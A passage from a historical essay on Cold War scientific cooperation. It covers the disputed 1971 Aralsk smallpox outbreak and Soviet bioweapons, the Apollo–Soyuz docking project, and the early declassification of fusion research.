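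When Zelicoff telephoned the scientist in May 2002, she said that she had felt well until she got home and had never left the ship, because only the men were allowed ashore. If she fell ill on 11 August, she was probably infected in the last days of July, and that onset date would also fit when her brother fell ill. Around 30 July the ship was probably south of the island, where the wind usually blew from the north. The scientist worked on deck more than anyone else, and she remembered no illness among the others.

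These dates do not rule out the ports, because the ship visited both in the same few days. Zelicoff's case therefore depends heavily on one woman's memory, thirty years later, of whether she went ashore.

### The dispute over its cause

Tucker and Zilinskas also published comments from outside specialists. Jack Woodall, an expert on emerging diseases, thought there was too little evidence to choose between a port and a weapon test as the source. Smallpox had begun to spread westwards from Afghanistan in 1970 and might have reached the Aral Sea along trade routes. Someone else might have bought cloth for the scientist in a port and brought the virus aboard with it. According to the Soviet report, a friend on the ship fell ill a day before she did, which contradicts her recollection. On the secrecy, Woodall pointed out that the Soviet Union often failed to report epidemics of any kind.

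Woodall also distrusted Burgasov, with good reason. Burgasov had spread the false story that contaminated meat caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, when the source was a military laboratory. He also got details of the Aralsk outbreak wrong, saying that everyone infected had died. But he described the ship and the infected technician before the Soviet report became public, so he clearly knew about the outbreak, though his account of its cause is harder to check.

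In reply, Zelicoff asked why the Soviet government would hide an imported case when it had reported earlier ones. Investigators had also looked for other cases around the Aral Sea and found none, which would be odd if the virus had arrived along a trade route. Zelicoff concluded that the origin "cannot be in doubt", but the evidence does not justify that much confidence. Janet Gilsdorf, another commentator, warned that governments in the region had many reasons to conceal smallpox, so the lack of reported cases proves little.

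Serguei Popov, a former Soviet weapon scientist, supported Zelicoff and wrote that the military had tested a smallpox weapon on the island in the early 1970s. His knowledge came from more than 16 years at Biopreparat, which did not yet exist in 1971, so it cannot establish what happened that July. Peter Jahrling, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, called the circumstantial evidence compelling.

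Critics objected most sharply to Zelicoff's suggestion that the virus was an unusually dangerous strain. Henderson called the analysis "regrettably flawed" and saw nothing in the ten cases to support the idea. Ronald Atlas and Richard Clover noted that vaccination in Aralsk had been patchy, which could explain why the disease spread as it did. Peter Merkle cited an apparently natural outbreak among American servicemen in Japan in 1945–46 that killed 10 of 17 patients. These objections weaken the claim about the strain but have little bearing on where the virus came from. Henderson himself took the outbreak in Aralsk as further evidence that the Soviet Union was working on a smallpox weapon.

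A weapon test is the more likely explanation because it accounts for the scientist's story, the ship's route and the lack of other known cases, but this is still an inference. Several commentators wanted to see preserved samples from the patients, and Woodall also suggested looking for the ship's log and the wind records. Zelicoff and three other scientists wrote to Russia in July 2002 asking for samples of the virus, but had received none by the time he replied to his critics.

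### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Soviet weapon programme was legal in 1971. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war but allowed states to develop and store them. The United States had given up its own offensive programme in 1969. On 10 April 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The Moscow summit, with its agreement on medicine and public health, followed a month later.

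The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, ordered a large expansion of the weapon programme shortly after it agreed to sign the Convention. The government set up a new directorate in the defence ministry and hid weapon work inside Biopreparat, a civilian network that produced medicines. This work was under way when the Soviet Union ratified the Convention in 1975, so the country was in breach from the start. The Convention had no effective way to check whether its members complied.

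The assessments that Tucker and Zilinskas reviewed suggest that American intelligence agencies had no firm evidence of an offensive Soviet programme from the 1950s through the 1970s. Tucker and Zilinskas also found no sign that the agencies had noticed the Aralsk outbreak. The West seems to have first heard about the smallpox work in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who had defected to Britain, described it to British intelligence. Soviet scientists at Novosibirsk, in Siberia, later told an American named Malinoski that they were working with the virus, according to The American Prospect.

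Kenneth Alibek, the former deputy head of Biopreparat, defected in October 1992. He told Congress that Biopreparat had employed about 32,000 people at 40 sites, more than half of the whole programme (Alibek, 1999, *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*). This is consistent with Tucker and Zilinskas's total of about 60,000. His claim, reported by The Independent, that the Soviet Union had stockpiled some 20 tons of smallpox agent is harder to confirm.

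In April 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the programme had continued in violation of the Convention for some twenty years, so the evidence for the breach does not depend on defectors. The main evidence for the work on smallpox is the testimony of people who had served the Soviet state, including Pasechnik, Alibek, Popov and Burgasov. They had different jobs and left at different times, but all described such work, so it almost certainly took place, though its scale is uncertain.

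### Whether eradication helped the weapon programme

The Soviet Union was helping to eradicate smallpox while it developed a smallpox weapon, which raises the suspicion that the eradication work served the weapon programme. It could have done so, because the Moscow institute received specimens from the WHO's campaign and the health ministry had done work for the military since the 1920s. If Burgasov's account is true, at least one senior health official knew about the smallpox tests and kept quiet.

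The evidence that anything passed from the campaign to the weapon programme is weak. Tucker and Zilinskas's history of the programme describes no case in which the military used a specimen, a laboratory result or a foreign contact from the campaign. Sandakhchiev recalled mutual suspicion, but that is not evidence that either side misused the research. He was also not a neutral witness, because he had directed Vector, a Siberian laboratory that belonged to Biopreparat.

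The weapon programme could also have gone ahead without the eradication campaign. The military could get the virus from cases imported into the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Zagorsk institute was already studying smallpox in 1954, four years before Zhdanov proposed eradication and long before specimens from the intensified campaign began to reach Moscow. The campaign may still have helped the programme, but confirming that would require access to secret archives.

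The eradication campaign did not reveal the weapon programme to its American participants. Foreign doctors gained no right to enter Soviet defence institutes, and years of good relations with Soviet virologists did not alert Washington to the work at Zagorsk. The Soviet Union did help eradicate smallpox, but its conduct in the campaign was a poor guide to its conduct elsewhere.

### The remaining virus

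Eradication helped any state that wanted a smallpox weapon, because countries stopped vaccinating once the disease was gone. While most people had some immunity, an attack could do only limited damage. With no new vaccinations and the protection from old ones fading, a government that secretly kept the virus would have a more powerful weapon each year. But an epidemic could also spread back to the attacker's own people if they too had lost their immunity.

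The WHO tried to reduce the number of laboratories that held the virus. There were 75 in 1975, but by 1984 only the Institute for Viral Preparations in Moscow and the CDC in Atlanta remained, according to *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*. In 1994 the Russian stock moved from Moscow to Vector, which was more secure but had been part of the Soviet weapon programme.

Scientists disagreed about whether to destroy the remaining smallpox virus. Kreeger reported in *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists* that the WHO's expert committee decided unanimously in September 1994 that the risk of an accident or attack outweighed the virus's value for research. Sandakhchiev objected that destroying civilian stocks would not answer questions about secret military work. In 1996 the World Health Assembly set 1999 as the date for destruction, but the virus was still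 in storage after that date passed, according to *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era*.

The arguments have changed little since. Kreeger and, more recently, Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, report that supporters of keeping the virus want it for research, while opponents think scientists can do the necessary work without it. Supporters also fear that other stocks exist. In 2014 six forgotten vials from the 1950s turned up in a Maryland laboratory, so even a government that meant to declare everything had lost track of some of its virus. Opponents reply that manufacturers can make vaccine without the live virus, and a review the WHO commissioned in 2010 found that the stocks served no essential public health purpose.

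In 2024 the Assembly nevertheless endorsed keeping the virus stocks for research on smallpox and the related disease mpox. It plans to review the question by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* show that its teams have inspected both laboratories since 2009. They visited Vector in October 2023 and November 2025, while Russia was at war in Ukraine.

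The United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026 (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). Three months later, the CDC still admitted WHO inspectors to its Atlanta laboratory. According to WHO (2026), the inspectors found nothing that needed immediate correction but asked for a plan to address lesser problems.

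## Apollo–Soyuz, 1970–1975

The Soviet Union could help to eradicate smallpox without letting Americans see inside its defence institutes. A joint spaceflight required more openness because each crew's lives would depend partly on the other country's spacecraft. Although the Soviet space programme belonged to the secret industry that also built missiles, the two governments agreed to dock an American Apollo with a Soviet Soyuz, and the crews met in orbit on 17 July 1975.

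### From the Moscow talks to the summit

The idea came from Thomas Paine, the head of NASA. In July 1970 he wrote to Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, proposing that the two countries develop docking equipment to fit both their spacecraft. The race to the Moon had ended with the American landing a year earlier. In April 1970 an emergency had nearly killed the crew of Apollo 13, and no Soviet craft could have docked with a stranded American one, as RussianSpaceWeb's *Origin of the Apollo-Soyuz project* explains. Keldysh invited a group of specialists to Moscow that October.

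Most of what is known about the negotiations comes from the American side. *The Partnership* (Ezell and Ezell, 1978), NASA's official history of the project, draws on interviews the Ezells recorded at the joint meetings in Houston. When they asked for Soviet help, Soviet officials politely replied that they did not wish to discuss history.

Robert Gilruth, the director of NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, led the five Americans who flew to Moscow. American diplomats, defence officials and intelligence officers had all told them to expect failure. According to *The Partnership*, the officials warned that the Soviets would talk and talk and in the end "break our hearts". Instead, the hosts took them to the cosmonauts' training centre on the first morning and let them lie in the seats of a Soyuz simulator. Two days later Konstantin Feoktistov, who had designed much of the Soyuz, produced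 a draft agreement. The American engineer Glynn Lunney estimated that it contained 98 per cent of the text the two sides signed on 28 October.

The officials had judged the Soviet Union by its earlier refusals, but its position had changed. Jenks (2021), in *Androgynous Coupling and the Engineering of Peace*, which draws on Soviet engineers' memoirs and the Academy's archive, suggests that a successful robotic Moon mission in September 1970 let the Soviets negotiate as equals. Paine had offered to let a Soyuz visit Skylab, the planned American space station. The Soviets turned this down because it would have given Soyuz a secondary role and required them to share design details when the Americans might not share as much in return.

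The October agreement covered only future spacecraft. In January 1971 George Low, NASA's acting head, suggested a flight with the existing Apollo and Soyuz craft, which he thought would give the engineers something more concrete to work on. After the Soviets launched their first space station, Salyut, that year, both sides planned to dock an Apollo with a Salyut instead.

The White House wanted a firm recommendation by 15 April 1972, in time for the Moscow summit. Low went back to Moscow in early April with Lunney and Arnold Frutkin, who handled NASA's foreign relations. To keep the trip secret, Low's secretary bought his tickets from an ordinary travel agent. On the morning they left, the New York Times published an interview in which a Soviet academician mentioned the meeting.

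Vladimir Kotelnikov, standing in for Keldysh, opened by unexpectedly proposing to use a Soyuz instead of Salyut, which had only one docking port and would cost too much to fit with another. Low accepted almost at once. The change cut the number of launches from three to two. *The Partnership* notes that it also avoided drawing attention to the Soviets having flown a space station when NASA had not.

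Low was less accommodating about management. He told the Soviets that without firm agreement on organisation, documents and schedules, he might advise Nixon against the flight. The two sides agreed on seventeen points. Each country's control centre would direct its own spacecraft, and the commander of the host craft would decide what to do in an emergency on board. The technical directors would speak regularly by telephone, and each control centre would immediately pass television pictures from space to the other.

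On 24 May 1972, Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed the space agreement, which set the flight for 1975. *The Partnership* contrasts this with the arms agreement signed two days later, which had no such timetable. A docking also had to succeed only once, while arms control required both countries to restrain themselves for years.

### Rescue and détente

Officially, the project was to test docking systems that would let either country rescue the other's crews. Vladimir Syromyatnikov, the chief Soviet docking engineer, thought the 1969 film *Marooned* had partly inspired the Americans. In the film, a Soviet spacecraft reaches a stranded American crew but cannot dock with their ship.

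The political purpose, to give détente a visible product, carried more weight in the decision to fly. The October 1970 agreement had envisaged a common docking system for future craft, which engineers could have developed without a joint mission by 1975. The mission would not create a working rescue service, because it was to be the last Apollo flight. According to *The Partnership*, the Houston planners who proposed the mission wanted a public demonstration in which both countries could show equal skill. NASA fact sheets collected in *Apollo Soyuz Test Project* suggested that the most important result might be "mutual confidence and trust".

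Rescue was still more than a pretext, because it shaped the hardware. If the governments had wanted only a handshake, NASA could have fitted a socket for Apollo's existing docking probe into the nose of the Soyuz. Low had favoured this cheap solution at first. The engineers instead built a new mechanism that they hoped to use on later spacecraft.

### One interface specification, two mechanisms

Both countries' earlier docking systems used a probe on one craft and a cone-shaped socket, called a drogue, on the other, so two craft with the same part could not dock. On Apollo, the probe and drogue also blocked the passage between the ships until the crew removed them.

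The Houston designer Caldwell Johnson proposed an "androgynous" system, in which both craft would carry matching docking gear. The Soviet translator did not know the word, but Syromyatnikov knew the idea because he had been working on something similar for two years. The design also removed a problem of prestige. Engineers on both sides called the two halves of the older systems male and female, and Johnson later joked that neither country wanted to play the female part in front of the world.

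In the new system, each craft carried a ring with three guides, or "fingers", spaced around an open passage. Docking went as follows:

1. The active craft extended its ring, while the passive craft kept its own ring drawn in.
2. The fingers of the two rings slid between one another and brought the rings into line.
3. Capture latches caught hold, and the active craft's mechanism absorbed the remaining motion.
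4. The active craft pulled its ring back, drawing the two ships together.
5. Structural latches locked the ships together around a sealed tunnel.

Either craft could take the active role in docking while the other stayed passive, so a rescuer could dock with a disabled ship. This also let the two governments plan two dockings, with each country's craft active once.

The countries needed only an interface specification, an agreed description of how two separately built systems must fit together. They did not have to build the mechanism jointly or show each other how all of it worked. Syromyatnikov and three colleagues spent a week in Houston in the spring of 1972 drawing up the specification. As *The Partnership* recounts, the Americans drew the capture ring, the guides and the main structural ring, the Soviet engineer Yevgeny Bobrov drew the structural latches, and another American checked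 that the dimensions were compatible. They produced four sheets of drawings. The American engineer William Creasy joked that the sheets broke the drafting rules of both countries and probably several others, but the basic design needed only small refinements in five later revisions.

Each country then built its own mechanism with what Syromyatnikov called its "own methods, concepts, and components". The two teams tested scale models and seals together to see whether the parts matched. This let them check each other's work without inspecting each other's factories.

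The Americans wanted four fingers on the docking mechanism and the Soviets wanted three. Johnson accepted three because the number hardly mattered, and colleagues in Houston swore at him for giving in. He also supported the Soviet claim to have invented the design, although Jenks concludes that the two sides had reached it at about the same time. NASA lost no technical advantage by letting the Soviets take the credit, though it hurt some pride at the agency.

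The Soviets treated their institutions much as they treated their hardware. The Academy of Sciences dealt with NASA on behalf of the secret industry that built the spacecraft. The Soviets also built a test site for the project away from their usual military-industrial facilities. Although this arrangement could protect a rocket's design, it could not establish whether the air in a Soyuz was safe for an American to breathe.

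### Two atmospheres and an airlock

Soyuz carried ordinary air at sea-level pressure, 760 millimetres of mercury, while Apollo carried pure oxygen at 258 millimetres. A cosmonaut who went straight from Soyuz to Apollo would have risked the bends, in which nitrogen dissolved in the body forms painful bubbles when the surrounding pressure falls.

Air is about 21 per cent oxygen and 79 per cent nitrogen, so in Soyuz oxygen supplied about 160 millimetres of the pressure and nitrogen about 600. The nitrogen dissolved in a cosmonaut's body would be in balance with those 600 millimetres. Inside Apollo, at a total pressure of 258 millimetres, it would be at about 2.3 times the pressure around it (600 ÷ 258). To prevent bubbles, the cosmonaut would first have to breathe pure oxygen for a long time to wash out the nitrogen.

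A common atmosphere would have removed the problem, but the limits of the two ships did not overlap. Apollo could not operate above 325 millimetres, and Soyuz could not safely contain more than 40 per cent oxygen because of the fire risk, according to *The Partnership*. With the usual 160 millimetres of oxygen for breathing, Soyuz would have reached the 40 per cent limit when its total pressure fell to 400 millimetres (160 ÷ 0.4). At Apollo's maximum of 325 millimetres, the air in Soyuz would have been 49 per cent oxygen.

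NASA therefore built a docking module, a cylinder about three metres long and one and a half metres wide, which Apollo carried on its nose. It served as an airlock, so crews could move between the two spacecraft with almost no change to the pressure in either. An astronaut on the way to Soyuz entered the module, closed the hatch to Apollo, raised the pressure to match that in Soyuz and opened the hatch at the other end. On the way back, the crew lowered the pressure again.

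An airlock alone would not have prevented the bends, because a person coming from sea-level pressure would still have needed to breathe pure oxygen for a long time. To solve this, the Soviets agreed to lower the pressure in Soyuz to about 520 millimetres during the joint flight. Oxygen stayed at 160 millimetres and nitrogen fell to 360, which reduced the ratio of Soyuz's nitrogen pressure to Apollo's total pressure from 2.3 to 1.4 (360 ÷ 258). The oxygen content rose to only 31 per cent, well below the fire limit. NASA said that the crews could move to Apollo without a lengthy period on pure oxygen.

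The change meant altering the Soyuz life-support system, and the Soviets tested it on a rehearsal flight, Soyuz 16, in December 1974. That crew reduced the pressure to 540 millimetres within nine hours of launch and to 510 the next day. On the joint flight, where docking came about 52 hours after the Soyuz launch, such a schedule would give the cosmonauts' bodies more than a day to lose nitrogen. Each country thus took on part of the problem, the Americans by building the new module and the Soviets by modifying Soyuz.

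### Working groups, translators and habits of design

Lunney and Konstantin Bushuyev, the two technical directors, supervised joint working groups of Soviet and American specialists. The number of groups rose from three to five in July 1972, and they covered the flight plan, guidance, docking, communications and life support. The groups met alternately in the two countries and signed minutes in both languages.

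Before the telephone link, letters went through embassies and translators, and one exchange in early 1971 took almost a month in each direction. Calls were quicker but not always easier. On an early call, the American interpreter needed several attempts to establish that Bushuyev was already on the line.

Meetings were slow as well. Pete Frank, who led the American side of the flight-planning group, complained in his notes that "translations cannot be trusted" and that everything took about twice as long to say in Russian. During the April 1972 negotiations, a sentence both sides had accepted sometimes became a completely different agreement when translated from Russian back into English. According to *The Partnership*, the communications group found that a diagram could often immediately clear up an argument caused by a written sentence.

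Translation also revealed a Soviet backup plan that nobody had mentioned. In July 1972 the two sides spent hours arguing over which ship should launch first. The Americans wanted Apollo to go first because it could stay up for almost two weeks and wait for Soyuz, which had supplies for about five days. That night Clarke Covington, a NASA engineer, had an interpreter read the Soviet proposal aloud and learned that the Soviets would have a second Soyuz and rocket ready in case the first attempt failed. This removed the American reason for launching Apollo first. The Soviets confirmed the plan the next morning, but the Americans never found out why they had not mentioned it earlier.

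The engineers also had different ideas about what made a spacecraft safe. NASA relied on spare components, so that if one failed the crew could switch to another and continue. Soyuz parts generally had a single function, and if one failed the cosmonauts landed as soon as possible. Christopher Kraft, Gilruth's successor in Houston, described the difference this way in the foreword to Ezell and Ezell's history.

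The Soviets wanted a second valve on the docking module's gas vents, while the Americans were content with one good valve and some extra gas. Apollo could lose up to a tenth of a pound of gas an hour, about ten times as much as Soyuz, because it carried more to replace what leaked. The Americans assumed that Soyuz did too, and learned only later that it had no stored gas, which explained why the Soviets kept begging them to reduce their leaks.

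The other great difference was automation. Ground controllers could make two Soyuz craft find each other and dock, while the cosmonauts mainly monitored the systems. American astronauts expected to fly their ships themselves. *Aviation Week*, the American aerospace magazine, reported in January 1974 that Soyuz was in some respects less capable than the Mercury capsules of almost thirteen years earlier. The comparison had some basis, since Soyuz had no onboard computer, but it was designed to orbit the Earth and did not need the navigation equipment that took Apollo to the Moon. Automation also served a purpose, because the Soviets wanted uncrewed ships that could resupply a space station. Their Progress craft began doing so in 1978.

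### What the Soviets disclosed about their failures

Three cosmonauts died on 30 June 1971 as Soyuz 11 returned from the Salyut station. Two weeks later, the public report of the Soviet investigation said only that the cabin had lost pressure because the ship's "sealing" had failed. When Gilruth asked whether Apollo might have the same weakness, the Soviet academician Boris Petrov assured him that it could not, but did not name the part that had failed. The Americans could not tell whether the Russian word, *germetizatsiya*, meant that a seal had broken or that the cabin had leaked in some other way.

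Bushuyev gave the full explanation in October 1973, at a review that Low had requested partly for this purpose. According to *The Partnership*, the twelve small explosive charges meant to separate two sections of the spacecraft fired all at once instead of one after another. The shock opened a valve that should have stayed shut until the ship was much lower. Air escaped at an altitude of 168 kilometres, and the crew, who had no spacesuits, died within about 30 seconds. Investigators identified the valve from traces of explosive powder in its throat and from records showing that the ship's thrusters had fired to counter the push of the escaping gas.

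Bushuyev also said that engineers had redesigned the valve and tested it on two uncrewed flights, and that Soyuz would now carry two people instead of three to leave room for spacesuits. American specialists found that his account matched the flight data the Soviets gave them. They had already concluded that the fault did not threaten the docked phase of the joint mission, so the Soviets were disclosing more than the mission's immediate safety required. Bushuyev apparently had to persuade many people at home to allow the disclosure.

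The Soviet account of Soyuz 15 was less satisfactory. In August 1974 the spacecraft failed to dock with the Salyut 3 station and returned after two days, landing at night. The day after launch, Bushuyev told Lunney in one of their regular telephone calls that Soyuz 15 was testing an automatic docking system and had nothing to do with the joint mission. The formal minutes from September stated that some readings had gone outside their limits and that the crew had switched the system off, but also that the crew had landed after completing the "planned flight program". According to *The Partnership*, General Vladimir Shatalov was more direct with reporters in Houston, telling them that controllers had ended the flight because the system was not working properly.

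The central Soviet claim was nevertheless sound. Apollo would do the manoeuvring to find Soyuz on the joint mission, so a fault in the Soviet automatic approach system mattered little. NASA could also judge the modified Soyuz by the flight of Soyuz 16, which American stations tracked. The Soviets offered five days' notice of that launch if NASA would keep the information from the press. NASA declined and learned of the launch shortly after it happened.

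### Safety, cost and technology transfer

Senator William Proxmire, who chaired the subcommittee that handled NASA's budget, was the project's most persistent critic in Congress. After Soyuz 15, he asked for a full safety review and warned NASA not to risk astronauts' lives for the diplomatic benefits of détente. NASA replied that its joint safety reports already examined each hazard for its effect on the mission.

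Proxmire objected again two weeks before launch. Two cosmonauts had been aboard Salyut 4 since May, and on 2 July he released testimony from Carl Duckett, a deputy director of the CIA, who doubted that the Soviets were "in good shape to handle two missions at once" (*The Partnership* reproduces the statement). Proxmire wanted NASA to delay the launch until the Salyut crew had landed. NASA refused, saying it had full confidence in the Soviet controllers, according to Time's *APOLLO-COI-03*. The concern was reasonable, but the Soviets managed both flights without mishap.

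Criticism of the cost was harder to answer. The American share was roughly $250 million, even though NASA used an Apollo and a Saturn rocket left over from earlier programmes. Some newspaper writers called the mission "a costly space circus". *The Partnership* records that Robert Hotz, the editor of *Aviation Week*, thought the decision to spend scarce space money on it was "the real tragedy for this country". NASA could point to 27 experiments and, according to its mission report, the first known detection of a source of extreme ultraviolet radiation beyond the solar system. But an Apollo could have carried the ultraviolet telescope without meeting a Soyuz, so the extra expense of the docking has to be justified by the docking system and the political benefits.

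Critics also called the project a technological giveaway. Kraft answered that NASA's systems were already described in technical journals, and that nobody could build an Apollo by reading a book or visiting a factory, because it took years of small steps and many experienced people. Only about a hundred Americans and at most two hundred Soviets dealt with each other directly. Kraft directed the centre that ran the project, so he had an interest in this conclusion. His argument is also stronger for whole spacecraft than for individual techniques. NASA supplied some hardware, including radio sets designed for Apollo's lunar lander, and Soviet managers saw first-hand how NASA planned and documented a mission.

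It is hard to measure which side gained more, but Soviet secrecy gave the Americans one advantage. NASA had always worked largely in public, so the Soviets could already read a great deal about Apollo, while almost everything the Americans learned about the inside of Soyuz, its failures and its control centre was new to them. The Soviets gained prestige by appearing before the world as the equal of the country that had landed on the Moon.

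### The flight

Soyuz took off on 15 July 1975 with Alexei Leonov and Valery Kubasov. Apollo followed seven and a half hours later with Thomas Stafford, Vance Brand and Deke Slayton. The ships docked on 17 July and stayed docked for nearly two days. During that time the crews visited each other, shared meals, exchanged flags and carried out five joint experiments.

The planners worked hard to treat the two sides equally. Each man spoke the other crew's language, so that the listener, whose understanding mattered most, heard his own. The mission badge was round so that neither ship's name had to come first. Accommodation followed the old rule of reciprocity from the academic exchanges. Jenks relates that Soviet officials closed a comfortable hotel they had prepared for American observers after the KGB and the Foreign Ministry complained that Soviet observers in Houston had nothing as good.

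The first meeting was supposed to take place in Soyuz, which the Soviet flight director, Alexei Yeliseyev, considered a small victory. But when the hatch opened, Stafford hung back in the docking module, and the famous handshake seems to have happened there. The Soviets later said it had happened in their ship.

The ships then separated and docked again, this time with Soyuz in the active role. The Soviet crew felt two hard jolts because Apollo's side thrusters had fired when the ship was meant to be passive, and the Soviets feared that the force might damage the docking gear. According to Yeliseyev, the Americans denied that the thrusters had been on until flight data proved it. Syromyatnikov later admitted that the Soviet side also bore some of the blame. The two sides agreed to draw as little attention to the incident as possible. Ezell and Ezell called the flight "nearly flawless", which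 is fair to the outcome but omits that the second docking may have come close to causing serious damage.

### Jenks's verdict on the political aim

Jenks treats the mission as a "technological fix", an attempt to solve a political problem by engineering. He argues that the docking system worked but did not solve the political problem. The design was meant to show two equal powers meeting without either dominating the other. Many Americans instead thought the Soviet Union was taking advantage of a weak American government. A crude parody in *Playboy* in December 1975 compared the docking to a subsidised sale of American grain to the Soviet Union. By contrast, the cover of the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil* showed the two ships squeezing a warrior labelled "Cold War" until he dropped his sword. Détente failed, and in 1983 Ronald Reagan announced a plan for missile defences in space.

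The conclusion that the flight did not save détente is correct, but the comparison of the two magazines is weak evidence about public opinion. *Krokodil* was an official Soviet publication, so its cover shows what the government wanted readers to think. American opinion had already turned before the launch. Syromyatnikov noticed much more hostility on his 1974 visit than in the two previous years, so the mission did not cause the change, though it failed to reverse it.

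Jenks also sets a demanding standard, since no two-day flight could have resolved the disputes over weapons and foreign wars that ended détente. The project did achieve a more modest aim, which was to show that the two countries could do something difficult together on an agreed date. But it left no permanent programme. The ships never met again, and the space agreement lapsed in 1982.

### The docking system after 1975

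The docking design long outlasted the political relationship. Soviet engineers developed a new version, APAS-89, so that their space shuttle, Buran, could dock with the Mir space station. Buran never carried a crew. After the Cold War, engineers adapted the mechanism for the American Space Shuttle, which used the resulting APAS-95 to dock with Mir until June 1998, according to Hackaday (2025).

The Shuttle then used APAS-95 at the International Space Station, where a version of it also joins the main American and Russian sections. In 2016 NASA began fitting adapters that convert the ports used by visiting American craft to a newer international standard. NASA had promised in a May 1975 fact sheet that the Shuttle and future Soviet spacecraft would use the common system, but this happened only after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

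## Fusion research from Harwell to ITER

Fusion research had no set end point, unlike Apollo–Soyuz, which had a launch date and left the two space agencies with no further joint task once the crews landed. Soviet, British and American physicists began to compare results in 1956. Some people then expected a solution within twenty years, but nobody has built a fusion power station yet. The physicists' exchanges led to ITER, an experimental reactor that Russia, the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the European Union are building in southern France.

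### How a tokamak works

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. The easiest reaction to use in a power station turns deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, into helium and a neutron. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at great speed. A reactor must therefore heat its fuel to more than 100 million degrees. The deuterium in a litre of water could yield about 300 times the energy in a litre of petrol, according to *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001).

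At such temperatures electrons separate from nuclei, and the gas becomes a plasma. Contact with a solid container would cool the plasma and damage the container. But the particles in a plasma carry electric charge, and charged particles spiral along magnetic field lines instead of crossing them. A tube wound with magnet coils can therefore hold a plasma, except at its two ends. Bending the tube into a ring removes the ends but causes another leak. The field is stronger on the inner side of the ring than on the outer, which makes the particles drift slowly up or down until they hit the wall.

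A tokamak is a ring-shaped device, invented in the Soviet Union, that corrects this drift with a second magnetic field. A transformer drives an electric current around the ring through the plasma itself, and the current produces a field that circles the ring the short way. The combined field lines wind around the ring like the stripes on a barber's pole. A particle following one of these lines passes above the centre of the plasma and then below it. An upward drift carries it away from the centre in the upper half and back towards it in the lower half, so the drift largely cancels out. The current also heats the plasma, as it would a wire.

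### A secret programme

Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm worked out the principle of holding fusion fuel with magnetic fields in 1950, while designing the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Sakharov had been reviewing a letter from Oleg Lavrentyev, a Red Army sergeant on the island of Sakhalin, who proposed using electric fields. Sakharov doubted this would work, but it led him to think of magnetic fields instead.

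Soviet fusion research first had a military purpose. A fusion reactor produces neutrons, which can turn other elements into bomb material. Sakharov calculated that a ring-shaped reactor with a radius of 12 metres could make up to 100 grams of tritium a day for hydrogen bombs, or 80 times that amount of uranium-233, which can fuel an atomic bomb. Shafranov and colleagues conclude that the Soviet government decided to fund the work because of this prospect.

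A false report from Argentina led both superpowers to move faster on fusion research. In March 1951 President Juan Perón announced that Ronald Richter, a German physicist with a secret island laboratory, had achieved controlled fusion. Stalin approved the Soviet programme on 5 May, and Princeton University signed a contract for secret American research on 7 July.

Soviet security was so tight that for a time even top-secret reports used code words, such as "goo" for plasma, "altitude" for temperature and "jet" for a magnetic field. Vitaly Shafranov, who joined the programme in 1952 at what later became the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, could not read Sakharov's and Tamm's reports on the magnetic reactor until 1958.

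At first, most of the Soviet effort went into the pinch, a simpler device in which a strong current squeezes a gas with its own magnetic field. In July 1952 one group detected neutrons, a possible sign of fusion. Lev Artsimovich, who led the programme, demanded thorough checks, and physicists soon found that the pinch became unstable before it could get hot enough. Physicists measure plasma temperature in electronvolts, each equal to about 11,600 degrees. For years the Soviet machines reached no more than 30 electronvolts, or about 350,000 degrees.

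### Harwell and Geneva, 1956–1958

Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet nuclear programme, decided that fusion research should no longer be secret. In 1955 he told a wider circle of Soviet scientists about it at a closed conference. In April 1956 he sailed to Britain with Khrushchev and the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, and on 26 April he lectured to about 300 physicists at Harwell, Britain's main nuclear research centre. Margerison wrote in a newspaper report that summer, *International Race to Harness Atomic Fusion*, that Kurchatov agreed to speak at short notice but had prepared for the invitation before leaving Moscow.

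Kurchatov's 1956 lecture, published that year as *The possibility of producing thermonuclear reactions in a gaseous discharge*, dealt with pinches. It gave equations, diagrams and high-speed photographs but announced no breakthrough. According to ITER's *60 years ago*, the audience learned that Soviet physicists had been working along much the same lines as the British and Americans and had met the same puzzles.

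Western governments were slow to respond. Many American officials suspected a trick to make naive physicists give away secrets. In the House of Commons, the Labour politician James Callaghan asked whether British scientists could now publish more. The minister R. A. Butler answered that the lecture did not require "any special acceleration" of declassification (Hansard, 1956).

Scientists in the secret fusion programmes found ways to talk at conferences in Stockholm in 1956 and Venice in 1957. Their papers on hot gases mostly avoided the word fusion, but they could recognise one another from the contents. In January 1958 the British announced that ZETA, a large ring-shaped pinch at Harwell, had reached a temperature of 300 electronvolts, and they published the results in *Nature* alongside American papers. The temperature turned out to be wrong.

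On 30 August 1958 the American and British governments announced that they had fully declassified their fusion programmes. Two days later a United Nations conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy opened in Geneva. Artsimovich called it "a fair of ideas", and the Soviet Union released four volumes of its own papers there.

The most admired idea there was an American design, the stellarator, which produces winding field lines without a current in the plasma. Lyman Spitzer of Princeton had invented it. Kurchatov was so impressed that he urged the builders of T-3, a new Soviet tokamak, to make a stellarator instead. Shafranov and a colleague, Stanislav Braginsky, compared the two designs and found that the tokamak had a wider chamber for the same length, which kept the plasma away from the walls, and could carry a larger heating current. Their comparison saved the tokamak, which the new openness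 had nearly led the Soviets to abandon.

### Whether difficulty explains the opening

The usual explanation for the release, that fusion had proved too hard to have military or commercial value in the near future, is partly right. By 1956 both superpowers had hydrogen bombs and could make the materials for them in ordinary nuclear reactors, so neither needed a fusion reactor for its arsenal. Soviet experiments had also stalled. Western politicians gradually accepted that collaboration at this stage concerned basic science and posed no military threat.

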